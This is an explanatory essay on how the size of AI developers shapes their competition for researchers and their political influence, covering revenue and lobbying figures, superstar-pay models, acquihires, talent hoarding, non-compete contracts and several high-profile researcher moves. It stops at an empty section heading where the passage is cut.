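# How Organisation Size Affects Talent Competition and Political Influence in AI Development

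## What organisation size means and which effects are at issue

An AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models. Some developers are whole companies, others are divisions of much bigger ones, and they vary enormously in size. "Size" can mean headcount, revenue, capital spending (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) or market value. A larger developer can usually afford more computing power and more researchers, and so may build better models. It may also have advantages that have little to do with how good its models are. It can outbid smaller rivals for scarce researchers, employ more lobbyists, spend more on election campaigns, and perhaps get a hearing from officials more easily. The large sums involved do not establish how strong these advantages are or whether size itself produces them.

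### Who develops frontier AI

"Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the United States in late 2026, much frontier development happens inside very large companies for which AI is one business among several: Google, owned by Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Microsoft. Their older businesses are huge. Google Services, the segment that includes Search and YouTube, brought in $96.3 billion of Alphabet's $127.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In the same quarter, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

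OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent companies whose main business is AI. Anthropic still depends partly on companies it competes with for users, since almost half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Former leaders of OpenAI founded two of the better-known small start-ups, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Comparisons of size mostly leave such companies out because private start-ups in the United States need not publish accounts.

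OpenAI is private too, and outsiders learn its revenue from what it tells investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on a person familiar with the matter, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put revenue for the quarter at almost three times the year-earlier level. OpenAI's valuation is the price in a funding round, which Deutscher (2026) also reports as unconfirmed in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Anthropic was in much the same position until it filed a prospectus in October 2026 and listed its shares in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion according to Combs (2026) in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. Its third-quarter revenue figure is from Bloomberg, as cited by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Alphabet and Meta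 publish results every quarter. For Alphabet, Rijo (2026) gives the capital spending in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 cites Business Insider for the headcount in *谷歌逆势扩招* (2026).

| Developer | Headcount | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Revenue against a year earlier | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Value | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
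| Google (all of Alphabet) | 198,933 (30 June 2026) | $127.6bn | up 25% | $51.4bn | – | Xinhua; Rijo; IT之家 |
| Meta | – | $64.6bn | up 26% | $34.9bn | – | Xinhua |
| Anthropic | 5,300 (end of September 2026) | $16.8bn | about 13.5 times (first half of 2026) | – | $1.5tn (19 November 2026) | Nolan; Mowshowitz; Combs |
| OpenAI | – | $10bn | almost 3 times | – | $1.25tn (November 2026) | The Straits Times; Deutscher |

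Dashes are gaps in the data and do not mean zero.

Alphabet has the highest revenue, followed by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, but it ranks last of the four in revenue growth. Alphabet also spends the most on data centres and equipment, though Meta spends a larger share of its revenue on them, 54% for the quarter against Alphabet's 40%. The gap between Alphabet and Anthropic is much larger by headcount than by revenue. Alphabet employs about 37 times as many people and takes in less than eight times as much money. Anthropic's revenue per employee topped $6.6 million over the twelve months to September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

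Cash gives a different picture of size. Alphabet and Meta both spent more in the quarter than their businesses brought in. Free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.12 billion at Meta. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Alphabet could still raise large sums. It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the same three months, and the ability to borrow on that scale is itself a feature of a large company. Capital spending is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out computing power that a developer rents. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about four times Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, though the two sums are not directly comparable because a commitment is a promise of future payments.

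Market value is the least steady measure. Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, reached $114.99 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, then slipped to about $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Between the high and the mid-afternoon price, the company lost more than $300 billion of value, though its staff and customers were the same. Because market value is a forecast of how large a company will become, it is a poor guide to what the company can do this year. It is still useful for judging what the shares are worth to somebody deciding whether to work there.

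For Google and Meta, all these figures describe the parent company. Its revenue is a fair measure of how much money the AI division could use, but its headcount is a very poor measure of how many people build models, since most of Alphabet's staff do other things.

### Better models, or just a bigger company

A non-capability effect is a consequence of a developer's size other than what its models can do. Sales figures tend to reflect capability effects, which come from the models. When OpenAI's revenue jumped in the third quarter, The Information's source credited demand for its newer models and its products for businesses. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same months, and Mowshowitz blames a period when its models compared less well with rivals'.

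Meta's lobbying is a clearer example of size having an effect without capability. Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence laws or decisions. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports a count by the reform group Issue One, in which Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, by far the most of 11 technology companies. Yet in its results for the third quarter of that year, Meta (2026) described the newly launched Muse and Muse Wonder as "our first frontier model". By its own account, then, Meta had no frontier model when it outspent all the companies that did. Advertising paid for the lobbying, and a technical lead in AI cannot explain it.

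In most cases, the effect of size is harder to isolate. A developer may be large because its models are good, since good models bring in revenue that pays for researchers, who then build the next models. An official who meets with a large developer may be influenced by its size or may want to know what its models can do. Wealth and reputation also complicate the picture, and a famous laboratory with a small staff can attract people whom a larger, less exciting one cannot. Comparing developers with equally good models but very different sizes would help separate these effects, but there are only a few developers at the frontier, and such pairs are scarce.

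### Large, larger than rivals, and growing

Alphabet's workforce grew by 11,830 in the year to June 2026, which is more than twice Anthropic's entire workforce but only about 6% growth for Alphabet. Whether the absolute or the relative number matters depends on the effect. An office in Washington costs roughly the same whoever opens it, so any developer above a certain absolute size can afford one. Competition for a researcher depends on relative size, because doubling every developer's budget would raise the researcher's pay without leaving any developer better placed to win.

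Growth is easily confused with size, but the two can affect hiring differently. Someone paid partly in shares will care how far the shares can still rise, and on that measure a small company that doubles every year may be more attractive than a very large one that has stopped growing. After jumping in the third quarter, OpenAI's annualised revenue (a sales pace scaled up to twelve months) stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If OpenAI found hiring harder in December than in September, its size would be an unlikely explanation, because its revenue had barely changed.

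The average effect of being large also differs from the effect of growing a little more. A developer's first lobbyist gives it somebody who knows which committee is drafting what. Alphabet had 88 lobbyists in early 2026, and an eighty-ninth would presumably add much less. Being large could therefore matter a great deal even if growing larger hardly matters, and a developer deciding whether to expand needs to know the effect of growing larger.

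For hiring, somebody has put numbers on this. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. They estimated how strongly a firm's past AI hires predict its next ones, in a model where

new hires ∝ (accumulated past hires)^α.

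With α = 1, a firm with ten times the past hires gets ten times the new ones, and with α above 1 it gets more than ten times as many. For AI workers in the United States, α was estimated at 1.046, which means about 11 times the new hires for a firm with ten times the past ones. For other workers α was 0.965, or about 9 times. Larger firms therefore hire far more AI workers, but only slightly more than in proportion to their past hires. A firm with 10% more past hires can expect about 10.5% more new ones. Even this may overstate the effect of size, since, according to the paper, lasting differences in how attractive firms are could also produce the pattern.

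Two other findings by Li and colleagues make size look even less decisive. First, leading positions in the AI network turned over quickly. Among the most central tenth of American firms, 72.6% kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. Second, a firm's position in the network was related to its market valuation even after accounting for AI staff, other staff, assets and cash. A rise of one standard deviation in PageRank, a score that is high for firms with many links to other high-scoring firms, was associated with a valuation about 2.3% higher the following year. The records stop in 2022, before OpenAI and Anthropic approached their present size, and they cover all AI workers, including those in banks and supermarkets as well as laboratories. They are useful for understanding how such markets behave, but they can't establish how frontier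 developers compete now.

### Researchers and politics

Size could give a developer many kinds of advantage, but the two that matter most for how AI develops are a greater ability to hire researchers and engineers and more influence over governments.

Talent competition and political influence are connected because a government that wants to regulate AI needs advice from people who understand it, and many of those people work for the developers. Li and colleagues stress that workers have know-how that is not written down in any manual. An employer that hires many of these people gains their work and also becomes the one officials have to consult.

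Money also connects the two effects, since the same budget pays for staff and for political access, but staff cost far more. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $17 million a day. By Issue One's count, its federal lobbying for the whole first quarter cost $1.56 million, or a little over two hours of personnel expenses. All four companies in the table can afford lobbyists, but researchers are expensive enough to strain their budgets. If the larger companies do have more influence in Washington, the lobbying budget is unlikely to be the whole reason.

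A developer can also lose staff over its politics. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that many employees had joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. Such a company has to consider its employees' views as well as its commercial interests when it chooses political positions.

### What would have happened otherwise

Claiming that size had an effect means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the developer had been smaller or had not spent the money. Totals of spending and hiring, however large, do not measure influence because they leave out the counterfactual.

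Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying, while Alphabet, with about twice Meta's revenue, spent $4.13 million, so lobbying does not simply follow size. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. Meta was in a legal fight with American states over social media and teenagers' mental health, which it settled in August for $9.89 billion, and some of its 86 lobbyists presumably worked on that dispute. Anthropic more than quadrupled its lobbying in a year, and its relations with the White House were rocky in the quarter when it did so. Trouble with officials more likely led these companies to lobby than resulted from their lobbying.

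Adding up lobbying spending across companies is also an unreliable measure of influence, because the companies may have different aims. In spring 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield frontier AI developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed a different bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and would create an incident reporting system. A total for "AI industry lobbying" would combine the two efforts as if they had the same aim. Some of the money in any such total is also spent lobbying legislators who would have voted the company's way anyway.

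Hiring totals have the same defect. Google did not say what jobs its 11,830 extra employees held, so they may include many AI researchers or few. The total also doesn't show what those researchers would otherwise have done. If Google had been half its size, a researcher it hired from a university might have gone to Meta and done much the same work, in which case Google's size changed little except who employed them. Or the researcher might have stayed at the university and taught students, in which case Google's size changed a good deal.

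Researchers can sometimes approximate the counterfactual by comparing similar firms. Li and colleagues matched firms whose position in the hiring network had suddenly improved with firms that had followed a similar path until then, and found that the improved firms later gained value relative to their matches. However, matching firms on their past paths can miss other causes of the gain. For example, a firm about to release a strong product may attract researchers and investors at the same time. The method also requires enough similar firms, which a sample of thousands could provide in this study, but Google and OpenAI have few comparable firms, if any.

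## How larger developers obtain researchers: pay, computing power and team purchases

A developer that wants a particular researcher can offer more pay, promise more computing power, or take over the researcher's whole team. Larger developers can afford more of each. They also have reason to spend more, because the same researcher is usually worth more to them than to a small rival.

### Why the same researcher is worth more to a larger developer

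In a 1981 article on superstars, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why the best people in some occupations earn far more than others who are almost as good. When technology lets one performer serve a much larger market, as recordings did for singers, a slight edge in quality brings in much more money. The economist Robert Frank gives the example of a company with $10 billion in annual earnings that is choosing between two candidates for chief executive. If the better candidate would raise earnings by 3%, choosing that person is worth $300 million. At a company a hundredth of the size, the same difference in talent would be worth $3 million.

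Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), put this reasoning into a formula:

value added = C × T × S^γ

Here T is the manager's talent, S is the size of the firm, and C is a constant that sets how much talent matters. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how quickly the value of talent rises with firm size. If γ is 1, talent is worth twice as much in a firm twice the size. If large firms are harder to change than small ones, γ is below 1 and size matters less.

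For an AI researcher, the natural measure of S is the computing budget to which the researcher's ideas apply. Suppose a researcher can make training more efficient, so that a developer gets the same model for 1% less money. The middle column below shows this saving, which is 1% of the budget. The last column shows the values if γ is one half and the researcher is still worth $10 million to the smallest developer.

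| Training budget | Value of the researcher, γ = 1 | Value of the researcher, γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $71 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $45 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |

With the lower exponent, a fiftyfold difference in budget becomes a sevenfold difference in value. Gabaix and Landier's evidence on chief executives fits a γ of about 1. γ could be lower for AI research, for example if a large developer takes longer to adopt a new method across all its teams.

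Senior researchers are valuable largely because they know which experiments not to run. According to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on hiring in China that draws on interviews by the news outlet 36氪, the computing for one full experiment on a large model costs tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million). One wrong choice can therefore cost more than several researchers earn in a year. The industry calls the knowledge that prevents such mistakes a "recipe". It covers matters such as the mix of training data and the size of the model, and few people have it. A recruiter quoted in the report estimated that about 200 people could lead a large training run in China.

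How highly a developer values a training specialist depends on its training budget, which can be very different from the size of the company. Some of Alphabet's capital spending pays for data centres that serve Search and cloud customers, and those data centres gain nothing from better training methods. Anthropic has far less revenue than Alphabet but very large computing commitments, so it may value a training specialist just as highly.

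Computing power also attracts researchers directly, because testing an idea on a large model can make their careers. According to 华尔街见闻, many young Chinese researchers think that working on the core training of a leading model would help them more than extra cash now. This preference helps any developer with enough computing power, including start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A very large company that divides its chips among many teams may have less to offer each researcher than its total number of chips suggests.

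### What the winning bidder has to pay

The researcher's pay depends on the size of the second-highest bidder, as long as it stays below the most the winner would be willing to pay. Suppose all three developers in the table bid (with γ at 1) and the researcher takes the highest offer. The middle developer will go no higher than $200 million, the amount it would gain from the hire. The developer with the $50 billion budget would gain $500 million, but it can win with slightly more than $200 million and keep almost $300 million of the value. If the middle developer were not hiring, a little over $10 million would be enough.

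Real bidders do not know each other's limits, and researchers care about more than money. A researcher who would give up $100 million to work for the middle developer will still join the largest one for a little over $300 million. The researcher would choose the middle developer if that preference were worth more than the $300 million margin.

Gabaix and Landier extend this from one auction to a whole market. In their model, the best managers end up at the largest firms because this creates the most value. The same holds for two researchers, one who can improve training by 1% and another who can improve it by 0.9%. If the better one joins the developer with the $50 billion budget and the other joins the one with $1 billion, the gains total $509 million ($500 million plus $9 million). Swapping them lowers the total by $49 million, to $460 million ($450 million plus $10 million).

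Pay in the model then depends on both the firm's own size and the size of a typical large firm. With the exponents that Gabaix and Landier consider realistic,

pay ∝ (size of a typical large firm)^⅔ × (own size)^⅓.

In Gabaix and Landier's model, a firm eight times as large as another pays its chief executive only twice as much. But if every large firm grows eightfold, pay also rises eightfold, because all the firms competing for talent now value it more. Small differences in talent can also lead to large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns over 500% more.

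Later evidence on chief executives is mixed. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat tested the theory on data from 2004 to 2011 and found that pay followed firm value. Between 2007 and 2009 average firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28%, and over the next two years they rose by 19% and 22% respectively. However, *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* found no evidence that shared pools of talent explain the long rise in executive pay. The theory also implies that firm size should matter more for pay in industries where executives' skills transfer easily between firms, but the study found very little sign of this.

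The comparison with researchers is also imperfect, because a company has one chief executive but a developer can hire hundreds of researchers. The largest bidder can therefore hire the second-best person as well as the best. But a second expert on the same problem adds less than the first, and both will want the same chips.

### What works against large employers

Shares in a very large company are a weaker attraction because they have less room to rise. After his company xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta, Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and promoted the greater growth potential of xAI's shares, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, described Anthropic's recruiting from larger companies in July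 2026. Anthropic was already valued at almost $1 trillion, but it could still offer growth. Somebody who received shares at that valuation would have gained about 50% by the time the company listed in November, before any dilution.

A developer also has to consider how one researcher's pay compares with that of colleagues. Meta offered Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, several hundred million dollars over several years. The package exceeded those of all Apple's top leaders except the chief executive, and Apple declined to match it. Apple could certainly have afforded to, but paying one person so much may lead colleagues to ask for more. If a developer with 1,000 researchers pays a newcomer $10 million and then has to give each of the others an extra $100,000 to placate them, the hire costs $110 million in total. At a developer with 20 researchers, the same raises would add only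 $2 million.

At the end of 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, raised the maximum pay for every job grade, apparently in part for this reason. According to 华尔街见闻, the change appeared to be mainly for AI researchers, whose pay no longer fitted the old grades. ByteDance's model-building division, Seed, had lost almost 70 key technical staff that year.

Some researchers are put off by how a company organises its work, whatever the pay. A ByteDance researcher told 36氪 that they had turned down a job at a large rival because it combined several unrelated kinds of work on images, any one of which could occupy a person for years. Tencent, another very large Chinese company, has addressed this by giving researchers from Silicon Valley whole teams to run. One recruiter tells candidates for such jobs that they would be one of several hundred top researchers at OpenAI but could be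 in charge in China.

Researchers accept less money for more freedom. Citing earlier studies, Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) reports that industry jobs that allow publication pay about 20% less than comparable jobs that forbid it. That discount would not let the small developer in the table compete, because its limit is a twentieth of the middle developer's. But it could easily decide which of two developers with similar budgets hires a researcher, so the weaknesses of large employers probably matter most when their rivals are also rich.

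### Holding pay down and keeping people from rivals

Monopsony power is an employer's power to hold pay down because workers have few other places to go. A textbook formula connects a worker's pay to what the worker adds to revenue:

pay = value added × ε / (1 + ε)

where ε (epsilon) is the percentage change in the number of people willing to work for the employer when it changes pay by 1%. With an ε of 4, workers receive 80% of what they add. With an ε of 1, when few would leave over a pay cut, they receive half. Monopsony therefore appears where moving is difficult or few employers can use a skill, and its signs are modest pay and few outside offers.

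Several rich companies have bid for the most famous AI researchers, so monopsony does not describe their situation. It is more plausible for people who are unknown outside their employer and whose skills are useful only on very large computing clusters. Takeovers could also increase monopsony power. In the earlier auction, the researcher got $200 million because a developer with a $20 billion budget was bidding. If the largest developer bought that rival, the next-highest bid would be $10 million. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke made a similar argument in 2025 about acquihires, which are takeovers made mainly to get a start-up's staff. Buying the start-up removes the employer most likely to compete for those people, so the buyer can pay them less than if it had hired them directly.

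Talent hoarding means employing people partly to keep them from a rival. It tends to raise hiring, whereas monopsony lowers pay. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) models when hoarding happens. In the model, two large firms compete in one market and a start-up operates in another, so neither firm would buy the start-up to remove a competing product. Each firm knows whether it could make good use of the start-up's staff, but not whether its rival could. One firm can bid first, and the other can bid only if the start-up rejects the first firm's offer.

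Some invented numbers that fit the model's assumptions make the incentive clear. Each large firm earns 100 and the start-up earns 10.

- If a firm that can use the staff well buys the start-up, it earns 130 before paying for it, and its rival falls to 70.
- If a firm that cannot use them well buys it, it earns 105, which is less than the 110 that the two earned separately. Its rival falls to 95.

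The start-up accepts any price of at least 10. A firm that cannot use the staff well would be left with 95 if it bought the start-up. If it waits, it keeps 100 if the rival cannot use the staff well either, but only 70 if the rival can. Buying is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival could use them well is above one in six. The firm then knowingly makes a bad purchase, and the staff produce less than they would have at the start-up or at the rival.

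Hoarding labour does more damage than hoarding technology because a firm that buys a patent it cannot use can license it to its rival, which benefits both, but it cannot license an engineer, so the waste persists. Benkert and colleagues find hoarding most likely when there are few competitors, especially when a dominant firm faces a challenger. It is less likely when firms bid at the same time or the start-up has strong bargaining power. Frontier AI has few competitors, but many firms pursue the best-known teams at once. The model therefore applies better to small, obscure start-ups than to famous ones.

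A ban on acquihires would help consumers most when good matches between firms and employees are moderately common. If good matches are rare, poorly matched firms do not think it worth paying to block a rival. If they are common, most acquihires move people to firms where they are more productive, and a ban would stop those too.

Someone at a large Chinese technology company told 36氪 that the company had listed a rival's ten most important model builders and tried to recruit all of them. It offered to help those who refused find investors for their own start-ups. Either result weakened the rival, even though the second gave the company no new employees. This is very close to hoarding, which employers seldom admit to. ByteDance keeps two similar teams in its most important research areas. Staff there described this as insurance in case a rival hires one of the teams away, though it could also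 look like hoarding.

### Meta's hiring drive of 2025

When Meta began hiring for its new Meta Superintelligence Labs in summer 2025, it offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The packages included large cash bonuses and compensation for the shares that recruits would lose by leaving their employers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also visited candidates at home.

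These sums are easier to understand when compared with Meta's spending on hardware. A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year. Meta's capital spending, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, is about $140 billion a year, so the recruit would cover the cost by making that spending just over 0.05% more productive.

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had spent 11 years at Meta before moving to OpenAI and then co-founding Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Zuckerberg first tried to buy the start-up for about $1 billion. When Murati refused, Meta approached more than a dozen of the start-up's roughly 50 employees. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the offer at $1.5 billion over six years. According to the Journal, the package could reach that amount with the highest bonuses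 and very strong growth in Meta's share price. A Meta spokesman disputed the newspaper's description. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) later reported that Tulloch had received $1.5 billion, which the earlier reports do not support.

Many people accepted Meta's offers, including Pang from Apple, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. By April 2026 Meta had also hired five founding members of Thinking Machines, part of the team that Murati had refused to sell. Others were not interested. The Wall Street Journal reported in summer 2025 that Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10. Not everyone it contacted got an offer, so these figures are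 weak evidence of how many people turned the money down, but most of OpenAI's staff clearly did not leave for Meta, despite its fame and large budget.

Rivals responded by improving their own pay. OpenAI let new employees' shares vest (become theirs to keep) sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Meta's offers therefore raised costs even for competitors that lost nobody. Gabaix and Landier describe a similar effect among chief executives, where a few firms that decide to overpay can push up pay at all the others. Small developers had more trouble matching the higher pay. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, which was discussing new funding at a $50 billion valuation, could not offer the same kind of pay. It lost several more staff in January, including co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who went to OpenAI.

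Tulloch left Meta in September 2026 after less than a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models, so Meta may already have had the work it most wanted from him. The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he was going to Anthropic, although neither company had confirmed it. Meta was still able to hire, and 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) reports that Metz moved from OpenAI to Meta in August, the same month that Zoph went from OpenAI to Google.

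### Hiring a team without buying the company

Large developers can also obtain researchers through a licence-and-hire deal, or reverse acquihire. The large company pays a start-up for a licence to its technology, usually a non-exclusive one. The founders and most valuable staff leave to join the large company, and the start-up uses the licence fee to pay its investors. The start-up then continues with new leaders and its remaining staff. The large company gets the team quickly without taking on the start-up's customers or legal troubles.

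In March 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection, a chatbot start-up, about $650 million, mostly for a licence, and hired most of its staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI. Other companies followed this pattern. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August for about $2.7 billion. In July 2025 it paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. OpenAI's agreement to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion had fallen through. Within days of Google's deal, Cognition, a rival coding start-up, bought the rest of Windsurf. In December 2025 Nvidia used the same structure to hire the leaders of Groq, a chip start-up, for a reported $20 billion.

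Meta instead invested $14.3 billion for just under half of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Benkert and colleagues also model partial purchases like this. Each wastes less talent than a full takeover, but firms make more of them, because a minority stake can be an attractive alternative to buying the whole start-up if it lets the owner block a rival's bid.

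The prices overstate what the researchers earn, since investors get much of the money. But they show that small companies could not keep their founders once a large one was willing to buy out everyone who might object. Direct recruitment is slower, and a start-up's founders may feel obliged to stay with their investors and staff. A licence fee compensates the investors, but not always the staff left behind.

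Regulators have struggled to fit these deals into merger law. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities of large purchases of shares or assets, but a non-exclusive licence together with a round of hiring may not count as either. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's hiring from Inflection as a merger, which gave it the power to block the deal, but cleared it in September 2024 because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped the matter because Inflection was too small in Europe to meet its thresholds and the national authorities that had asked it to step in withdrew their requests.

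Even a regulator with full powers might look for the wrong harm, because merger reviews focus mainly on whether two companies sell competing products. In the model by Benkert and colleagues, the products do not compete, and the harm comes from people ending up at the wrong company. To detect this, a regulator would need to know how productive the team would have been elsewhere, which the companies themselves may not know.

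### Noam Shazeer's two departures from Google

Noam Shazeer's career shows what such a deal can buy and how long it may last. Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and, with seven others, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He later worked on Meena, a chatbot that outperformed similar systems of its time, but Google thought it too risky to release. Shazeer left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters.

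The start-up raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, and people downloaded its app more than 1.7 million times in a week, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *刚刚，OpenAI把Transformer作者挖走了* (2026). But its models were expensive to run, and it was under pressure over the safety of its content. The August 2024 deal solved the founders' problem of scale, and Shazeer returned to Google and became a co-leader of Gemini, its main family of models.

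On 18 June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI, where he leads research on model architecture. Google had paid $2.7 billion and kept its most important recruit for only about 22 months. That would be over $120 million a month if the payment had covered only Shazeer, but it also covered the technology licence and other staff, so the true figure is lower.

Shazeer left Google for OpenAI even though Alphabet's quarterly revenue is about 13 times OpenAI's, contrary to what a crude reading of the size model would predict. 虎嗅网's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026) blames Google's layers of management. After Shazeer's return to Google, new chat products needed reviews by several departments, and each round could take months, whereas OpenAI releases products sooner and improves them afterwards. Google had also deleted a controversial internal post by Shazeer and restricted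 his posting.

Slow approvals are a good explanation for Shazeer's first departure, but there is weaker evidence that they caused his second. He gave no reason for leaving in the public statement quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), where he praised his Google colleagues and called the decision difficult. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which would make its shares attractive to someone joining beforehand. Without knowing what each company offered, outsiders cannot tell how much slow approvals mattered compared with the prospect of a large financial gain. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that another senior researcher, John Jumper, who led the work on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in the same week. Two departures so close together make a purely personal dispute less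 likely, but they are consistent with both slow approvals and the prospect of financial gain.

### Contracts that make leaving harder

Employers can also try to stop researchers from leaving for a rival. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. Under garden leave, the employee stays on the payroll during a notice period but does no work and cannot start another job.

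California does not enforce almost any non-compete clauses, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. English courts enforce them if they are reasonable in length and scope. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly held some researchers to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban the clauses nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect.

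AI changes so fast that even a short delay in joining a rival makes a researcher less valuable to it. Suppose a researcher's knowledge of their employer's methods loses half its value every six months. After a year of garden leave it is worth a quarter as much, so a rival that would have bid $200 million for it now bids $50 million. The current employer can then keep the researcher for much less, so the contract gives it monopsony power. A large developer can also more easily afford to pay people for a year in which they do no work.

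Where the law forbids non-competes, companies rely on shares that vest over several years, so that anyone who leaves early gives up money. ByteDance gives its AI staff a special class of shares and offers to buy them back at a stated price. Unvested shares help a company keep staff from rivals of similar wealth, but a much richer rival can pay for the lost shares, as Meta did in 2025. A non-compete binds however much a rival offers, so replacing non-competes with shares helps the largest bidders recruit from everyone else. Shares also do little to keep people who want to start their own companies, since they will leave sooner or later anyway, one investor told 36氪.

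### Whether AI makes researchers less scarce

All of this assumes that good researchers are scarce, but AI systems now do some of their work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the estimate. The figure does not mean that Anthropic needs 26% fewer researchers, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

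The size model suggests that better AI has two opposite effects on a researcher's value to a developer. That value depends on how much better the work is with the researcher than with the best available substitute, multiplied by the resources involved. As AI improves, the substitute gets better and the gap narrows. But a researcher who directs hundreds of AI agents can apply good judgement to far more resources. If the resources triple while the gap halves, the researcher's value (with γ at 1) rises by half, but if the gap falls to a tenth of its original size, the value drops by 70%.

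AI's effect on researchers' value probably depends on which skill it acquires next. As long as people choose research questions better than AI does, the few who choose best become more valuable, and those who mostly run experiments become easier to replace. If AI becomes equally good at choosing questions, even the best researchers will lose their scarcity value. Schneier on Security notes that technology companies are already betting that AI will replace many junior and mid-level engineers.

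Pay in China does not yet show that AI is making junior AI researchers cheaper to hire. According to 华尔街见闻, doctoral interns on core projects at the largest companies can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day ($700 or more), whereas the average two years earlier was about 10,000 yuan a month. Ordinary algorithm researchers now consider 2 million yuan a year the minimum acceptable pay, double the figure a year earlier. Rising pay does not rule out substitution, since demand may be growing faster than AI can replace people.

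If substitution does prove stronger, large developers may keep their advantage. They would buy research work mainly as computing power, so the size of their computing budgets would matter more. Slow approvals and internal pay grades, which have driven away some of large employers' best people, would matter less.

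## Where researchers move

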